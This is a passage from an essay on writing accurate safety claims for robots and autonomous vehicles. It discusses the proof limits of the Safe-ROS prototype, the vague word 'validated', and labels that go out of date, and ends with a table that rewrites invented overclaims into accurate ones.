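Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. In the prototype, the safety function and the navigation software share a computer, a laser scanner and the robot. The two use different programming languages, which gives some protection against a common software fault, but a broken scanner would affect both. The intended design has separate processors and redundant sensors.

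The paper states that its guarantees apply mainly to the safety function's internal decisions and leave out perception errors, message delays and actuator uncertainty. It does not establish that the robot as a whole is safe. Stopping may not be the right response, since the robot could stop beside a hazard. The paper calls its evaluation a proof of concept and lists fault injection, statistical simulation and further physical trials as future work.

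The paper's main contribution is a complete worked example, from a written requirement to a running robot, with every proof and test open to inspection. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the current safety function does. The architecture would be more useful for responses that a cut-off can't provide, such as driving the robot back to the door.

### How labels go wrong

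It is easy to label a whole system with a proof that covers only one component. In their evaluation, Benjumea and colleagues write that with a verified, independent safety function in charge, "critical safety properties are always preserved". Their proofs do not support "always" for a robot, because a missed obstacle or a lost message could defeat the safety function, and the prototype's safety function is not independent. Their discussion section is more careful. Naming the proved component in the first field of the label prevents this mistake, because "the stop agent satisfies this property" is hard to misread as "the robot is safe".

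The word "validated" can refer to anything from a test on a computer model to a year on the road. Level 5 on the Canadian scale has "validation" in its title, yet a technology can reach it without leaving a simulated environment. In the project on catching space debris that Farrell and colleagues describe, some requirements appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on the physical testbed revealed limitations of the hardware. If the engineers had stopped after the simulation and called the system "validated", readers would not have known that the hardware was untested. Writing "tested in Gazebo" or "tested on one robot in a laboratory" takes little more space and shows where the testing took place.

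Abstracts often omit the assumptions behind a theorem. *Safe-ROS* states in its abstract that the agent meets the safety requirement, and explains in the body that the proof replaces "immediately" with "eventually", but many readers will see only the abstract. When space is short, an author can at least keep the assumption most likely to fail. For claim (a), "if its brakes always deliver 6 m/s²" adds seven words.

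A label can also become outdated when the software changes. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) points out that changing a robot doesn't automatically trigger new formal verification, so the claims and their evidence gradually stop matching. For example, the Dafny proof in Safe-ROS concerns only the model, so it would still pass if a programmer introduced an error into the Python program.

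Some changes affect only some of the labels. When Benjumea and colleagues adjusted the navigation software, the proof about the agent was unaffected because it does not depend on how the robot navigates, but any count of how often the safety function stepped in would have needed repeating. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that engineers link each change to the claims, assumptions and tests it affects. The changes it lists include retrained models, new firmware, recalibrated sensors, different payloads and new groups of users. Simulator updates can also change results, so the label's third field needs version numbers for both the software and the simulator.

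### Four overclaims and accurate rewrites

The accuracy of a safety claim depends largely on its verb. "Proved" fits a theorem, "observed" or "had" fits a test result, and "is designed to" fits equipment that nobody has built. The van team presents a forecast as a fact when it says its monitor "will react" within 0.5 seconds. The overclaims in the table are invented, and each contains one of the errors described above.

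| Overclaim | Accurate rewrite |
|---|---|
| "The inspection robot is formally verified." | "A model checker verified that the robot's stop agent, whenever it believes an obstacle is too close, eventually believes that it has stopped. The proof does not cover the sensors, the reaction time or the rest of the robot." |
| "We have validated the van's collision avoidance." | "The van's software had no collisions in 1,000 episodes with simulated sensors and traffic. We have not tested it on a vehicle." |
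| "The van provably never hits the vehicle ahead." | "In our single-lane model, a van that starts with a safe gap never hits the vehicle ahead, provided that it knows the gap and both speeds, starts braking within 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² or more, and that the vehicle ahead brakes at 8 m/s² or less." |
| "The van's software has completed 1,000 simulated episodes without a collision." (700 of them used earlier versions) | "The current version had no collisions in 300 simulated episodes. Earlier versions had none in another 700." |

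The rewrites make the claims easier to use. An engineer who reads the third knows that the brakes need testing, and a regulator who reads the fourth knows which episodes to ask the team to repeat. The rewrites are longer, though, and a team may worry that they make its work look weaker.

Singh and colleagues narrow several claims from other fields in the same way. High success in the CARLA simulator shows that the recorded version of a driving system handled the modelled scenarios, not that the system is safe in a city. Tests of an attack detector on one water-treatment testbed show its performance only on that plant and against those attacks. A software agent that completes its tasks in a simulated web environment has shown only that it can do them with the permissions it had there. Singh and colleagues set the cap at "absent" for the wider claim that the agent can safely use people's real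 accounts, because the tests provide no evidence that anything would contain the damage from a mistake.
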